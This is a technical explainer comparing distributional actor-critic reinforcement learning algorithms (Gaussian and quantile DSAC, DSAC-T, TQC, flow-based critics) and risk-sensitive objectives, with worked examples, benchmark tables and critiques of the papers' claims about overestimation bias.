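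The limits also affect how well σ measures danger. Action A from the first section always returns 10, but the floor gives it a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0. Action B has a 5% chance of −28 and a true standard deviation of 8.7, but clipping at 10 treats the loss as if it lay 10 below the mean instead of 38, so the learned σ settles near 3.0. A Gaussian with that σ puts the average of B's worst 5% of outcomes at about 3.9, when it is actually −28. An unclipped Gaussian would have put it at about −8, so clipping removes most of the information about the rare loss that a Gaussian could have captured. The learned σ also includes variation in future entropy bonuses, because the critic models soft returns.

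### The argument for lower overestimation

Duan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why dividing by σ² should reduce overestimation. They simplify the setting to Q-learning with a list of actions and no entropy bonus. Random errors make the highest estimate at the next state too high on average, by an amount δ, so the target is too high by γδ. A small gradient step then passes part of this excess to Q(s,a). If one update raises an ordinary critic's estimate too far by Δ, it raises a Gaussian critic's estimate too far by

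Δ_D = Δ / σ²

When σ is at least 1, this is at most Δ. They also show that, once the true values have settled, σ tends to grow where targets vary widely and where the critic's errors are large. The Gaussian critic should therefore update most slowly where noise would otherwise cause the most overestimation.

The derivation holds for a single update under its assumptions, but it says little about the bias after many updates. The division by σ² shrinks the whole step, including the part that would correct an estimate that is already too high. Consider a state that leads back to itself with reward 1, whichever of two equally good actions the agent takes. With γ = 0.9 its true value is 10. If random errors between −1 and 1 raise the higher estimate by a third on average, learning stops when

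Q = 1 + 0.9 (Q + 0.33)

which gives Q = 13. The standard deviation does not appear in this equation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, a critic with σ = 1 passes the true value after about 146 updates and a critic with σ = 4 after about 2,345, but both end up at 13. Anyone who measured them in between would find less overestimation in the slower critic, simply because it had learned less.

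A Gaussian critic could still end up with a lower bias if it reduced the random errors themselves. Smaller steps average over more targets, which leaves less noise for the actor to exploit, but SAC with a lower learning rate would get the same benefit. A more distinctive effect is that dividing by σ² gives noisy targets less influence over the network weights shared by all states and actions, much as weighted least squares does with imprecise measurements. This relative weighting probably matters more than the overall slowdown, because the experiments use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size and so largely cancels any factor common to all the data. However, the weighting also makes the critic learn average returns most slowly where outcomes vary most.

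Duan and colleagues also prove that alternating exact distributional evaluation with policy improvement converges to the optimal policy when the number of actions is finite and rewards are bounded. That result doesn't apply to overestimation, which arises only when the estimates contain errors.

### What the first experiments found

The evidence that the method works is mainly experimental. Duan and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Four of the algorithms differ only in how their critics learn: Gaussian DSAC, SAC with clipped double Q-learning, SAC with the older double Q-learning, and SAC with one ordinary critic. To measure bias, they averaged the difference between the critics' estimates and the policies' actual discounted returns over the second half of training (1.5 to 3 million iterations).

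In the table, the first number in each cell is the average final return, and the percentage is the bias relative to the true value.

| Task | Gaussian DSAC | SAC, clipped double Q | SAC, double Q | SAC, one critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 10,824 (+5.3%) | 9,019 (−10.2%) | 9,844 (−4.6%) | 8,525 (+15.9%) |
| Ant | 9,547 (+3.5%) | 7,856 (−4.1%) | 7,682 (−16.7%) | 6,783 (+9.2%) |
| Walker2d | 6,920 (+17.7%) | 5,878 (−1.5%) | 5,881 (−12.8%) | 2,176 (+943.8%) |
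| HalfCheetah | 17,479 (−0.3%) | 17,300 (−1.0%) | 16,926 (−0.3%) | 16,445 (+1.6%) |

Gaussian DSAC has the highest average return on four of the five tasks, although its lead over ordinary SAC ranges from 22% on Ant to 1% on HalfCheetah. On the fifth task, balancing two linked poles on a cart, the four versions scored almost the same.

The comparison with one ordinary critic supports the claim that learning a distribution reduces overestimation. The paper's reported reductions of 10.53%, 5.76%, 926.09% and 1.89% are differences in percentage points. On Humanoid, the bias fell from 15.85% to 5.32% of the true value, a reduction of about two thirds. On Walker2d, the ordinary critic's estimates grew to more than ten times the true value, and the Gaussian critic prevented this. The experiment doesn't establish why the Gaussian critic reduced the bias, because all versions used the same learning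 rates, so the effect of weighting by σ² can't be separated from the effect of taking smaller steps.

The results are more mixed against the two double-critic methods. Duan and colleagues write that their estimates are more accurate in most cases. This holds for clipped double Q-learning, where the Gaussian critic has a smaller bias on three of the four tasks. Compared with the older double Q-learning, the Gaussian critic is clearly more accurate on Ant, less accurate on Humanoid and Walker2d, and equally accurate on HalfCheetah.

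The Walker2d results also cast doubt on the idea that better value estimates explain the higher returns. Gaussian DSAC's bias was twelve times as large as ordinary SAC's, and in the direction that usually does more harm, yet its return was about 1,000 higher. Either the bias was similar across actions and so did not change their ranking, or the new critic helped in some way that average bias does not measure.

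The team also put a Gaussian critic into TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm with a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus. Average return did not change on Ant, but it rose from 6,610 to 8,090 on Humanoid and from 4,864 to 6,270 on Walker2d, so the benefit does not depend entirely on the entropy bonus. Gaussian DSAC also took less time to train than SAC because it has only one critic to update.

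### Three refinements in DSAC-T

In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023) revised DSAC because it sometimes learned unstably and needed a different reward scale for each task. They call the new version DSAC-T.

The critic learns the spread of returns from the random draw Z′, but the draw also adds noise to updates of the mean. Suppose the next state's estimated return has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the reward is zero and γ = 0.99. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the target averages 49.5, but individual draws vary around it with a standard deviation of about 5. Updates therefore keep moving the critic's mean up and down even when it is already 49.5. DSAC-T reduces this noise through expected value substituting, which updates Q using the target critic's mean, as SAC does, and keeps the random draw for updating σ. The average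 update to the mean does not change.

DSAC-T learns twin value distributions by training two Gaussian critics. It builds its targets from the critic with the lower mean, and the actor also uses the lower of the two means. This applies clipped double Q-learning to distributions, but it requires the second critic network that the original DSAC was designed to avoid. DSAC-T also loses the original's speed advantage over SAC on Humanoid, where 1,000 iterations take 35.5 seconds, compared with 29.0 for the original DSAC and 35.0 for SAC.

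If a user multiplies all rewards by ten, both the errors and σ grow tenfold. The step (y − Q)/σ² becomes a tenth as large, even though Q now has to change by ten times as much. DSAC-T corrects this with variance-based gradient adjustment, which multiplies the critic's loss by ω, a running average of σ² over the data, replaces the fixed clipping bound with three times the average σ, and adds a small constant to the denominators to keep the steps from exploding.

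The factor ω removes the guarantee in the original argument. If half of the data has σ = 1 and the other half has σ = 4, then ω is 8.5. An error of 4 now causes a step of 34 in the first half and about 2.1 in the second, whereas an ordinary critic would take a step of 4 in both. Noisy data still has a sixteenth of the influence of quiet data, but the overestimation from a single update can be larger than in an ordinary critic. Relative weighting and the second critic are therefore the likelier reasons for any reduction in bias. *D2 Actor Critic* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) also combines a distributional critic with clipped double Q-learning.

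The new clipping bound adapts to the size of the rewards, but it still hides rare losses. If all the data resembled action B, σ would settle at about 2.6, even lower than with the fixed bound of 10.

Duan and colleagues compared DSAC-T with the first DSAC, SAC and four other algorithms on twelve tasks, again with five seeds. The table covers five of those tasks and gives the bias in units of discounted return.

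| Task | DSAC-T | First DSAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 10,829 (−42) | 9,074 (+207) | 9,335 (−82) |
| Ant | 7,086 (−11) | 6,862 (+39) | 6,427 (−25) |
| HalfCheetah | 17,025 (+24) | 16,541 (+73) | 16,573 (−5) |
| Walker2d | 6,424 (−1) | 5,413 (+73) | 6,200 (−5) |
| Hopper | 3,688 (−7) | 3,098 (+2,172) | 3,551 (+252) |

The first DSAC did much worse in this retest than in its own paper. Its average return was below SAC's on ten of the twelve tasks, although some of the gaps were tiny, and its bias was larger than SAC's on nine. On Humanoid, its bias of 207 was more than a fifth of the discounted return, compared with 5.3% in the first paper. The retest used a reward scale of 1 instead of 0.2, a clipping bound of 20 instead of 10, smaller networks and newer versions of the tasks. SAC's score on Humanoid hardly changed between the two papers, so the first DSAC's advantage seems to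 have depended on settings that suited it.

DSAC-T outscores SAC on most tasks, and its bias is smaller on eight of the twelve. The largest gains came on a two-legged walker that has to cross obstacles and a car-racing game that uses camera images. DSAC-T averaged 77 on the walker, compared with −14 for SAC, and scored 903 on the racing game, which SAC failed to learn. On Swimmer, it averaged 138, below DDPG's 146 and SAC's 140, so the claim that it matches or beats every baseline on every task is slightly too strong. The scores use the highest returns that each run reached in the last tenth of training, which can hide occasional failures late in a run.

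Further tests removed the refinements one at a time. On Humanoid, removing either expected value substituting or the second critic made learning less stable and lowered final returns. On HalfCheetah, the version without variance-based adjustment learned poorly when rewards were a tenth or a hundredth of their usual size, while the full algorithm performed about equally well at every scale tested.

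### What the Gaussian assumption costs

All these versions model returns as a distribution with a single symmetric peak. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a poor fit for tasks with several goals or complicated dynamics, and suggest diffusion models as a remedy.

*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Diffusion Policy* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier papers, presents such a version, called DSAC-D. Its critic is a diffusion model that starts from a random number and removes noise in a series of steps, each of which depends on the state and action, to produce a possible return. Repeating this many times gives a sample that can cluster around several values, for example when a car may either pass an oncoming vehicle at once or have to wait. A second diffusion model chooses the actions. Liu and colleagues report the best results on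 all nine MuJoCo tasks they tried, with a total average return more than 10% above existing mainstream algorithms and much less bias in the value estimates.

The DSAC-D paper attributes part of its improvement to better value estimates, on the grounds that a single-peaked return distribution easily biases them. A poor fit to the shape does not cause this bias by itself. For any fixed σ, the Gaussian critic's mean stops moving only when it equals the average target, however many peaks the targets have. The wrong shape could still harm the estimates indirectly by distorting σ, which changes how much weight different data get in a shared network. DSAC-D also changes the actor, so its overall improvement does not show how much the more flexible return distribution contributed.

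Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Flow Reinforcement Learning with State-Aware Exploration*, make a similar objection to the Gaussian and add that it fails to capture heavy tails. Their critic also turns random numbers into possible returns, using a learned flow that moves each number continuously to its final value. On Humanoid-run, a task in the DeepMind Control Suite, they report a return 112% above SAC's. They too changed the policy and the exploration method along with the critic. Their critic can represent unusual distributions, but the actor still learns from the average of the sampled returns. For action B, an average over 100 samples has a typical error of 0.87. A Gaussian critic avoids this sampling noise by outputting its mean directly.

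The main argument for keeping the Gaussian is that it outputs the mean directly. Duan and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises average return needs an accurate mean more than an accurate distribution, and that quantile critics have to approximate the mean from a limited number of quantiles. In *FastDSAC*, Lu, Dun and colleagues (2026) make a similar case against critics with fixed bins. Their algorithm adapts Gaussian DSAC to many simulations running in parallel. It had the highest final return, averaged over three seeds, on all four tasks in MuJoCo Playground, a set of robot simulations, ahead of DSAC-T and two fast algorithms with binned critics.

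The comparison is only weak evidence for the Gaussian critic, however. DSAC-T also has one, but it learned about as gradually as FastTD3, which uses bins, and both finished below FastDSAC. The gain more likely comes from another change by Lu and colleagues, which keeps the next action in each target within a fixed distance of the policy's average action. This makes the targets less noisy, but the critic then evaluates a policy with less extreme actions than the one that explores, so its distribution leaves out some of the outcomes that extreme actions would cause.

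### An untested way to use σ against risk

None of these experiments trained a Gaussian DSAC agent to avoid risk. Duan and colleagues discuss how to do so only in an appendix, where they suggest that the actor could maximise a low percentile of the estimated return instead of the mean, plus the usual entropy bonus. They report no test of this. The DSAC-T paper also mentions adding the variance to the actor's objective, but the DSAC-T actor was trained on the mean.

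For a Gaussian, the 5th percentile is Q − 1.645σ. With the first DSAC's floor and clipping bound, actions A and B both have a mean of 10, but their standard deviations are about 1 and 3.0, so their 5th percentiles are about 8.4 and 5.1. The actor would correctly favor A, even though the critic greatly underestimates how bad B can be.

A symmetric distribution creates a different problem when the rare outcome is good. Suppose action C returns 8 with probability 0.95 and 48 with probability 0.05. It has the same mean and standard deviation as B, and clipping affects both in the same way. The actor would therefore score B and C equally, even though B loses 28 one time in twenty and C never returns less than 8.

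## How does the quantile version of DSAC work, and why might it raise average return?

Quantile DSAC keeps the actor, entropy bonus and pair of critics from soft actor-critic (SAC), but each critic outputs quantiles of the soft return instead of a Q-value. It therefore doesn't need the Gaussian version's assumption that returns have a single symmetric peak. In the basic version, which Ma and colleagues also extend to risk-averse training, the actor still maximises the mean. This version scores higher than SAC on average return, though it is not obvious why learning the rest of the distribution should help an actor that maximises only the mean.

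### How entropy steadies the distribution

The distributional soft Bellman equation adds SAC's entropy bonus to the distributional one:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γ [ Z(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

For a fixed policy, the bonus does not affect convergence. It depends on the policy and the sampled action but not on the critic's estimate, so the update adds the same bonus to any two estimates, just as it adds the same reward. Ma and colleagues prove that the update is still a γ-contraction in the Wasserstein distance.

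When the policy changes, the update may not be a contraction. In the earlier example of a safe action and a gamble, underestimating the gamble by 0.02 made a greedy agent switch actions, which raised the error one state earlier to 1. An agent that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α) reacts less sharply. With α = 0.2, the same mistake lowers the gamble's probability from 51.2% to 48.8%, and the error one state earlier is about 0.035. This is still larger than 0.02, so the update is not a contraction. With α = 1, the error would shrink to 0.015.

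Ma and colleagues nevertheless prove that the distributions converge. The soft Q-values don't depend on the rest of the distribution, and they converge at the usual rate. The policy depends only on the soft Q-values, so it settles too, and from then on the critic is in effect evaluating a fixed policy. Their bound on the error after k + 1 updates is

d(Z_{k+1}, Z*) ≤ γ [ d(Z_k, Z*) + 2C_k + B√(C_k/α) ]

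where Z* is the limit, C_k is the largest remaining error in the soft Q-values, and B is a bound on the size of returns. The last term covers the mistakes that an unsettled policy can cause. It doubles when α falls to a quarter of its value, and as α approaches zero the guarantee disappears, as the greedy case would lead one to expect.

Entropy also gives the estimated return distribution a unique limit. Suppose action A always returns 10, while action B returns 12 but has a 5% chance of returning −28, so their averages tie. A greedy agent's estimated chance of losing 28 can jump between 0 and 5%. The softmax agent takes each action half the time, so its estimate settles at 2.5%. That estimate is correct only if the agent keeps randomising, because switching off the noise at deployment changes the return distribution. The proof also assumes exact distributions and a finite set of actions,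 neither of which the continuous-control algorithm has.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the smoothing on a chain of states. In each state the agent can go up, which ends the episode, or right, to the next state. Both moves give a noisy reward that averages zero, and going right from the last state gives a final reward of 1 minus a random amount. The best policy is to always go right. In plots of the first ten target distributions for going right from the first state, the distribution shifts abruptly at least three times with greedy updates, but changes a little at each update with entropy.

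The plots are better evidence that entropy smooths convergence than that it speeds it up, which is what Ma and colleagues conclude. The plots cover one small problem and don't show a measured distance from the limit, and the two versions approach different limits because the softmax agent sometimes goes up. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit for actor-critic methods, whose actors change gradually even without an entropy bonus.

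### One update of the algorithm

Each critic takes a state, an action and a quantile fraction τ and outputs the τ-quantile of the soft return. Ma and colleagues tried fixed, random and learned fractions. They chose random ones, which performed better than fixed ones and needed fewer parameters than learned ones.

For each update, the algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into 64 intervals of random width. It evaluates the critics at the midpoint of each interval and later weights each quantile by the interval's width. It then samples a next action a′ from a slowly changing copy of the policy and computes one target for each fraction τᵢ:

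yᵢ = r + γ [ min( Z̄₁(s′,a′; τᵢ), Z̄₂(s′,a′; τᵢ) ) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Both critics learn from all of these targets through the quantile Huber loss, with κ = 1. For the actor, the algorithm again takes the lower critic at each fraction, averages the results into a Q-value, and minimises α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a), as in SAC. (The paper is not consistent here: its main text gives the actor the lower of the two critics' means, and its pseudocode takes the minimum at each fraction.)

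Ma and colleagues keep the temperature fixed during training, at 0.2 for most tasks, 0.05 for Humanoid and 0.01 for BipedalWalkerHardcore, in which a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. In all experiments, they clip each reward to between −10 and 10, which they call essential for the obstacle course. A fall there gives a reward of −100, which clipping changes to −10. This may make learning easier, but the critic's lower quantiles then understate how bad a fall is.

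### Taking the lower critic at every quantile

SAC uses the lower of its two critics' mean estimates. Quantile DSAC takes the lower value at each quantile fraction, which gives a lower estimate. Suppose one critic has quantiles 0 and 10 and the other has 4 and 4. Their means are 5 and 4, so SAC would use 4. Quantile DSAC would use 0 and 4, which have a mean of 2.

This extra pessimism remains even when both critics are right on average. Suppose every quantile has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 4. The lower of two such errors averages −2.3, so the combined estimate is too low by 2.3 on average, however many quantiles there are. Averaging each critic's quantiles first, with 64 equally weighted quantiles, would cancel most of the error, and the lower of the two means would be too low by only 0.28 on average. In a real network, neighbouring quantiles tend to have similar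 errors, so the difference would be smaller.

Ma and colleagues show that their estimate is never higher than the usual minimum of the means, and they infer that their value networks are more accurate. That follows only if the usual minimum is too high. Duan and colleagues measured SAC's bias on four of the same simulated robots and found its estimates already 1% to 10% too low on all of them. Lowering those estimates further would have made them less accurate.

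The other evidence is that the two critics agree more closely in quantile DSAC than in SAC. Over the last million training steps, Ma and colleagues computed

ΔQ = 2|Q₁ − Q₂| / |Q₁ + Q₂|

and found it smaller for quantile DSAC. Closer agreement suggests less random error, but it cannot reveal an error that the critics share. Both learn from the same data and the same targets, so a target that is too low pulls both down together. Dividing by the size of the estimates also favours the agent with higher returns: a gap of 1 is 0.5% of a Q-value of 200 but only 0.4% of 250. A direct test would compare the estimates with the returns the policies actually earned, as Fujimoto and colleagues and Duan and colleagues did. Ma and colleagues don't report one, so it remains unknown whether quantile DSAC's estimates are more accurate than SAC's.

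### Benchmark results

Ma and colleagues trained each algorithm for 3 million steps with six random seeds. They tested each policy every 5,000 steps over ten episodes, then averaged the best result from each run. One baseline, TD4, is a version of TD3 that they built for the comparison. It has two quantile critics of the same kind as quantile DSAC's, but no entropy bonus.

| Task | Quantile DSAC | TD4 | SAC | TD3 |
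|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,138 | 4,034 | 3,634 | 3,814 |
| Walker2d | 5,624 | 5,797 | 5,361 | 5,364 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,725 | 13,396 | 15,148 | 12,149 |
| Ant | 7,729 | 5,791 | 6,387 | 5,224 |
| Humanoid | 8,673 | 7,256 | 6,547 | 6,119 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 318 | 318 | −36 | −13 |

Quantile DSAC scores higher than SAC on all six tasks. Its lead is 32% on Humanoid and 21% on Ant, but only 4% on HalfCheetah, where the spread between seeds is larger than the gap. TD4 also scores higher than TD3 on all six. The main change in both pairs is that quantile critics replace ordinary ones, so the results suggest that quantile critics help with or without an entropy term.

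Entropy seems to help most on Ant and Humanoid, where quantile DSAC scores well above TD4. On Walker2d, TD4 has the higher average, although its results vary more between seeds. Both algorithms reach 318 on the obstacle course, so entropy cannot explain why quantile DSAC succeeds there and SAC fails. Ma and colleagues also tested two older distributional algorithms, D4PG and SDPG, with the same kind of critic but without TD4's double learning. These algorithms scored 641 and 475 on Humanoid, far below every algorithm in the table, so a quantile critic alone was not enough to score well there.

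Two features of the comparison make the size of the gains uncertain. The quantile critics use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and can stabilise training by itself, but Ma and colleagues don't describe using it for SAC or TD3. The scores also average the best of 600 evaluations from each run, which favours erratic learning. If two algorithms perform equally well on average, the more variable one will have the higher maximum. The scores therefore measure the best policy each algorithm found during training, not how reliably it performed by the end.

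### Dropping the highest quantiles

*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) uses quantiles to control overestimation more finely than taking the minimum of several critics does. Taking the minimum permits only coarse adjustments, because the number of critics must be a whole number, and it discards every estimate except the lowest. The paper's algorithm, truncated quantile critics (TQC), pools the quantiles of all critics, sorts them and removes the highest few.

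The standard version has five critics with 25 quantiles each. For the next state and action, it sorts all 125 quantiles, typically drops the top ten, and uses the other 115 to build targets with SAC's reward, discount and entropy terms. Each critic learns from all 115 targets. The actor maximises the average of all 125 quantiles because the critics have already learned from truncated targets, and truncating again would apply the correction twice.

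The pooled quantiles of the critics in the earlier example are 0, 4, 4 and 10. Dropping the highest leaves an average of 2.7, which is between the 4 given by the usual minimum and the 2 given by quantile DSAC. This drops a quarter of the pool, whereas the usual setting drops 8%.

TQC lowers an estimate more when returns vary more, but this differs from risk aversion because TQC removes good outcomes. Dropping the top 8% of the exact distributions leaves action A at 10 and lowers B to 9.8. Action C, which usually returns 8 but has a 5% chance of returning 48, falls from 10 to 8. TQC therefore penalises a rare windfall much more than a rare disaster, and would rank B above C. It also lowers accurate estimates. For a Gaussian return, dropping the top 8% reduces the mean by 0.16 standard deviations at each backup.

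On five MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each, TQC had a higher average return than SAC, TD3 and a version of PPO. It scored 9,540 on Humanoid and 8,010 on Ant, while SAC scored 7,760 and 6,160. Kuznetsov and colleagues tuned the number of dropped quantiles for each task, dropping five per critic for Hopper, none for HalfCheetah and two for the others. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes that the best number depends on the environment, so TQC's results rely on tuning that a user would have to repeat for each new robot.

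They also measured bias directly on a single-state problem with a noisy reward, where they could calculate the true values. Across 100 seeds, TQC could reach a smaller bias and less variable errors than either the average or the minimum of several ordinary critics.

The most useful results for explaining quantile DSAC come from adding TQC's components to SAC one at a time, on Humanoid and Walker2d with four seeds. Larger critics did not consistently help. Replacing them with quantile critics of the same size improved performance on both tasks, most clearly on Humanoid. This version dropped no quantiles and took the whole distribution from whichever critic had the lower mean, so it was pessimistic in the usual way. The gain from quantiles therefore doesn't depend on quantile DSAC's harsher minimum. Adding truncation then made results steadier, and adding more critics raised returns further.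 On HalfCheetah, TQC scored 18,090 against SAC's 12,410 without dropping any quantiles.

The improvement takes more computation. On Humanoid, 1,000 steps of training took 10.7 seconds with SAC, 17.4 with two quantile critics and 36.8 with five.

### When the distribution cannot affect the mean

An agent that maximises the mean uses the distribution only to calculate that mean. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) asked when this mean differs from the one ordinary learning gives. In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, they compared a learner that estimates Q-values with one that estimates distributions. Both started with the same means and received the same experience.

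If each learner keeps a separate entry for every state and action, their estimates of the mean can stay identical forever. Suppose the distribution learner assigns equal probability to 0 and 10, and the agent receives a return of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner moves a tenth of the probability to the new outcome, which leaves 45% on 0 and 55% on 10, a mean of 5.5. The ordinary learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 5 to 10 and also gets 5.5.

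Lyle and colleagues prove that this holds after every update, with exact distributions or with bins that cover all possible returns. The means are equal for every sequence of experience, so they have the same variance and lead to the same choice of action. Modelling a distribution therefore does not, in general, make estimates of the mean less noisy.

The equivalence also holds for linear models, which compute each output as a weighted sum of fixed features, if the learner adjusts cumulative probabilities to reduce the squared Cramér distance. It fails if the learner adjusts the probability of each bin instead, and it can fail after a single update in a nonlinear model such as a neural network. These results prove that the two methods can differ, but not that the distributional one is better.

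In Lyle and colleagues' experiments, distributional learning was often worse than ordinary learning without a neural network. On CartPole (balancing a pole) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), an ordinary learner with linear features learned faster than the distributional ones and did better with few features. With neural networks, C51 generally learned faster than the ordinary DQN, although both eventually reached the same level on CartPole. A distributional learner that used the Cramér distance did worse than C51, especially on Acrobot. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the early layers of the network and from the way C51 turns its outputs into probabilities.

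The theorems don't cover quantile regression, which can give a different mean from an ordinary update even when values are stored in a table. Suppose the current quantiles are 0 and 8, at fractions 0.25 and 0.75, and the next target is 10. Without Huber smoothing, the lower quantile rises by a quarter of the step size and the upper by three quarters. A target of 1,000 would move them by the same amounts, but it would move an ordinary estimate, starting at the mean of 4, about 166 times as far as a target of 10 would. Quantile critics can therefore be less sensitive to extreme targets, but with some bias in the mean.

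Two papers do prove advantages for distributional learning. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, proves small-loss bounds, which show that their algorithms need less data when the best policy has a low expected cost. *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024) proves second-order bounds, which tighten as the variance of the returns falls. Similarly, when estimating an average from n samples, the typical error is the standard deviation divided by √n. If returns lie between 0 and 100, a guarantee based only on this range must allow for a standard deviation of up to 50. If the actual standard deviation is 5, a guarantee that uses it can be ten times tighter.

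These theorems don't explain quantile DSAC's results. Wang and colleagues fit distributions by maximum likelihood, then choose actions optimistically or pessimistically from the set of distributions still consistent with the data. Quantile DSAC fits its critics by quantile regression and doesn't search over such a set. The proofs also assume that the model can represent every distribution a Bellman update might produce, and nobody has shown that a neural network meets this assumption.

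### Possible explanations for the higher returns

Several explanations for the higher scores remain, but none has been proved for quantile DSAC. Ma and colleagues describe the standard MuJoCo environments as deterministic, so apart from random starting positions, most of the spread in returns comes from the agent's own random actions. A better model of randomness in the environment therefore can't explain the gains.

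The quantile Huber loss may make critics easier to train because it limits the influence of any single target. Classification losses offer a related advantage. Lyle and colleagues cite Imani and White (2018), who found that models predicted more accurately when trained with a distributional loss than with squared error, even with fixed features.

Ma and colleagues propose replacing their quantile loss with classification over bins. They cite Farebrother and colleagues' *Stop Regressing* (2024), which found that classification gives critics more expressive representations and makes them more robust to noisy targets. The main method in *Stop Regressing* doesn't learn a distribution of returns. It takes a single number as the target, such as 5.5, and spreads it over the neighbouring bins, even if the actual return is always 1 or 10. If this alone improves a critic, some of the benefit attributed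 to distributional learning may come from the form of the loss.

A second explanation is that predicting a distribution teaches the network more useful features. A quantile critic has to distinguish actions A and B, which an ordinary critic can treat alike, and what it learns could help later, when the policy or the estimates change. Lyle and colleagues list this as an open possibility.

Akgül and colleagues similarly argue that, for robots with many possible states, a return distribution carries information about future states that an agent would otherwise need an explicit model to capture. Their algorithm groups similar states in a compressed representation and learns quantiles there. They report that it performs substantially better on a broad set of tasks, but the compression also changes the learner, so a higher score would not show how much the distribution contributed.

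Pessimism could also raise returns without making values more accurate, because lower estimates may keep the actor away from actions whose values the critics have estimated poorly. This could explain part of quantile DSAC's advantage, but Ma and colleagues did not test it by comparing their minimum with the usual one. The step-by-step results for TQC suggest it isn't the whole explanation, since quantile critics helped there with the usual minimum.

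### Flow-based and gradient-aware critics

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* that a single Q-value gives too little information to train a flexible policy. Their policy can represent several distinct ways of doing a task, and they want a critic that can represent the distribution of returns just as flexibly. They work mainly on offline learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed dataset before it acts.

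Chen and colleagues use a target critic that, like the flow critic of Li and colleagues, turns random noise into possible returns in several small steps. Training an actor through all those steps would be slow and unstable, so they train a second critic to produce the same distribution in one step, using the quantile Huber loss. They report an overall gain of more than 10% over existing methods.

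The actor still maximises the average of the second critic's samples, plus a term that keeps it close to the actions in the dataset. It therefore still learns from the critic only through the slope of one average with respect to the action. If the richer critic helps, it must improve that average or its slope, so the explanations above apply here too.

Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, focus on the slope of the critic's estimate, which the actor follows to improve. An accurate estimate can have a badly wrong slope. If the critic's only error is a ripple of 0.01 sin(1000a), where a is the action, the value is never off by more than 0.01, but the slope can be off by 10.

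Debes and Tuytelaars's critic learns the joint distribution of the return and its slope with respect to the action. Calculating the slopes requires information about how a small change in the action would alter the next state and reward. Recorded transitions don't contain this information, so the algorithm trains a second network to simulate one step of the environment. Debes and Tuytelaars prove that the error in the actor's update is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the true and estimated slope distributions. This supports learning slopes, although an agent that maximises the mean return needs only their average.

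The guarantee of convergence for a fixed policy now also depends on κ, which measures how strongly small changes in states and actions affect what follows. The update is a contraction if γκ < 1, so with γ = 0.99, κ must be below about 1.01. If the physics makes outcomes more sensitive than that, the only way to restore the guarantee is to lower γ, which makes the agent more short-sighted.

Debes and Tuytelaars compared their algorithm with four others on six MuJoCo tasks, using ten seeds. Two of these had ordinary critics: a version of TD3 with a Huber loss, and MAGE, which learns slopes but not their distribution. Without added noise, the new algorithm only matched the baselines. It was ahead on three of the six tasks when they multiplied the robot's observations by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, chosen for each episode. It was also ahead on three when random disturbances altered the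 robot's position and speed. MAGE's performance dropped sharply on Walker2d and Humanoid under the observation noise.

In these tests, modelling the distribution helped when outcomes were random but made little difference otherwise. This is consistent with the benefit coming from representing chance, but it doesn't fit the gains that Ma and colleagues and Kuznetsov and colleagues found on the standard, noise-free tasks. The baselines may explain part of the difference. Debes and Tuytelaars gave their TD3 baseline a Huber loss, and if much of a quantile critic's advantage on those tasks comes from limiting the influence of extreme targets, an ordinary critic with such a loss would already have it. Their runs were also much shorter, at 150,000 steps for most tasks instead of 3 million, so they would have missed an advantage that appears late in training.

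## How does a policy learn to avoid bad outcomes?

A distributional critic changes which actions an agent prefers only if the actor's objective uses more than the mean return. Gaussian DSAC and the basic version of quantile DSAC both estimate how returns vary, but their actors maximise the average. Suppose action A always returns 10, while action B returns 12 with 95% probability and −28 with 5% probability. Both average 10, so the actor's objective does not favour A. To make the agent avoid B, a designer has to replace the average with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight.

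### From a distribution to a score

The mean gives every quantile of the return the same weight. A distortion risk measure changes the weights with a function g that rises from 0 to 1:

ρ[Z] = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(τ) g′(τ) dτ

Here F⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile and g′(τ) is its weight, so g(τ) is the total weight on the worst fraction τ of outcomes. If g(τ) = τ, the score is the mean. Action B's loss makes up the worst 5% of its outcomes, so its score is 12 − 40 g(0.05).

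Ma and colleagues use three such measures, each with a setting β that the user chooses. Conditional value at risk, CVaR(β), is the mean of the worst share β of outcomes:

g(τ) = min(τ/β, 1)

Outcomes in the worst β share get 1/β times their usual weight, and all others get none. With β = 0.1, half of B's worst tenth is a loss of 28 and the other half is a return of 12, so B scores their average, −8.

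The Wang measure comes from insurance pricing:

g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A positive β shifts weight smoothly towards bad outcomes but leaves some on the good ones. Wang(0.75) puts 18.5% of the weight on B's worst 5%, which gives a score of about 4.6. For a Gaussian return, the Wang measure is simply the mean minus β standard deviations.

Cumulative probability weighting (CPW) comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles:

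g(τ) = τ^β / (τ^β + (1 − τ)^β)^(1/β)

Ma and colleagues set β to 0.71 to match human choices, which gives extra weight to both the worst and best outcomes. With this setting, B scores 7.7.

Mean-semideviation (MSD) works differently. It subtracts from the mean a penalty for outcomes that fall below it:

ρ[Z] = E[Z] − β √( E[ min(Z − E[Z], 0)² ] )

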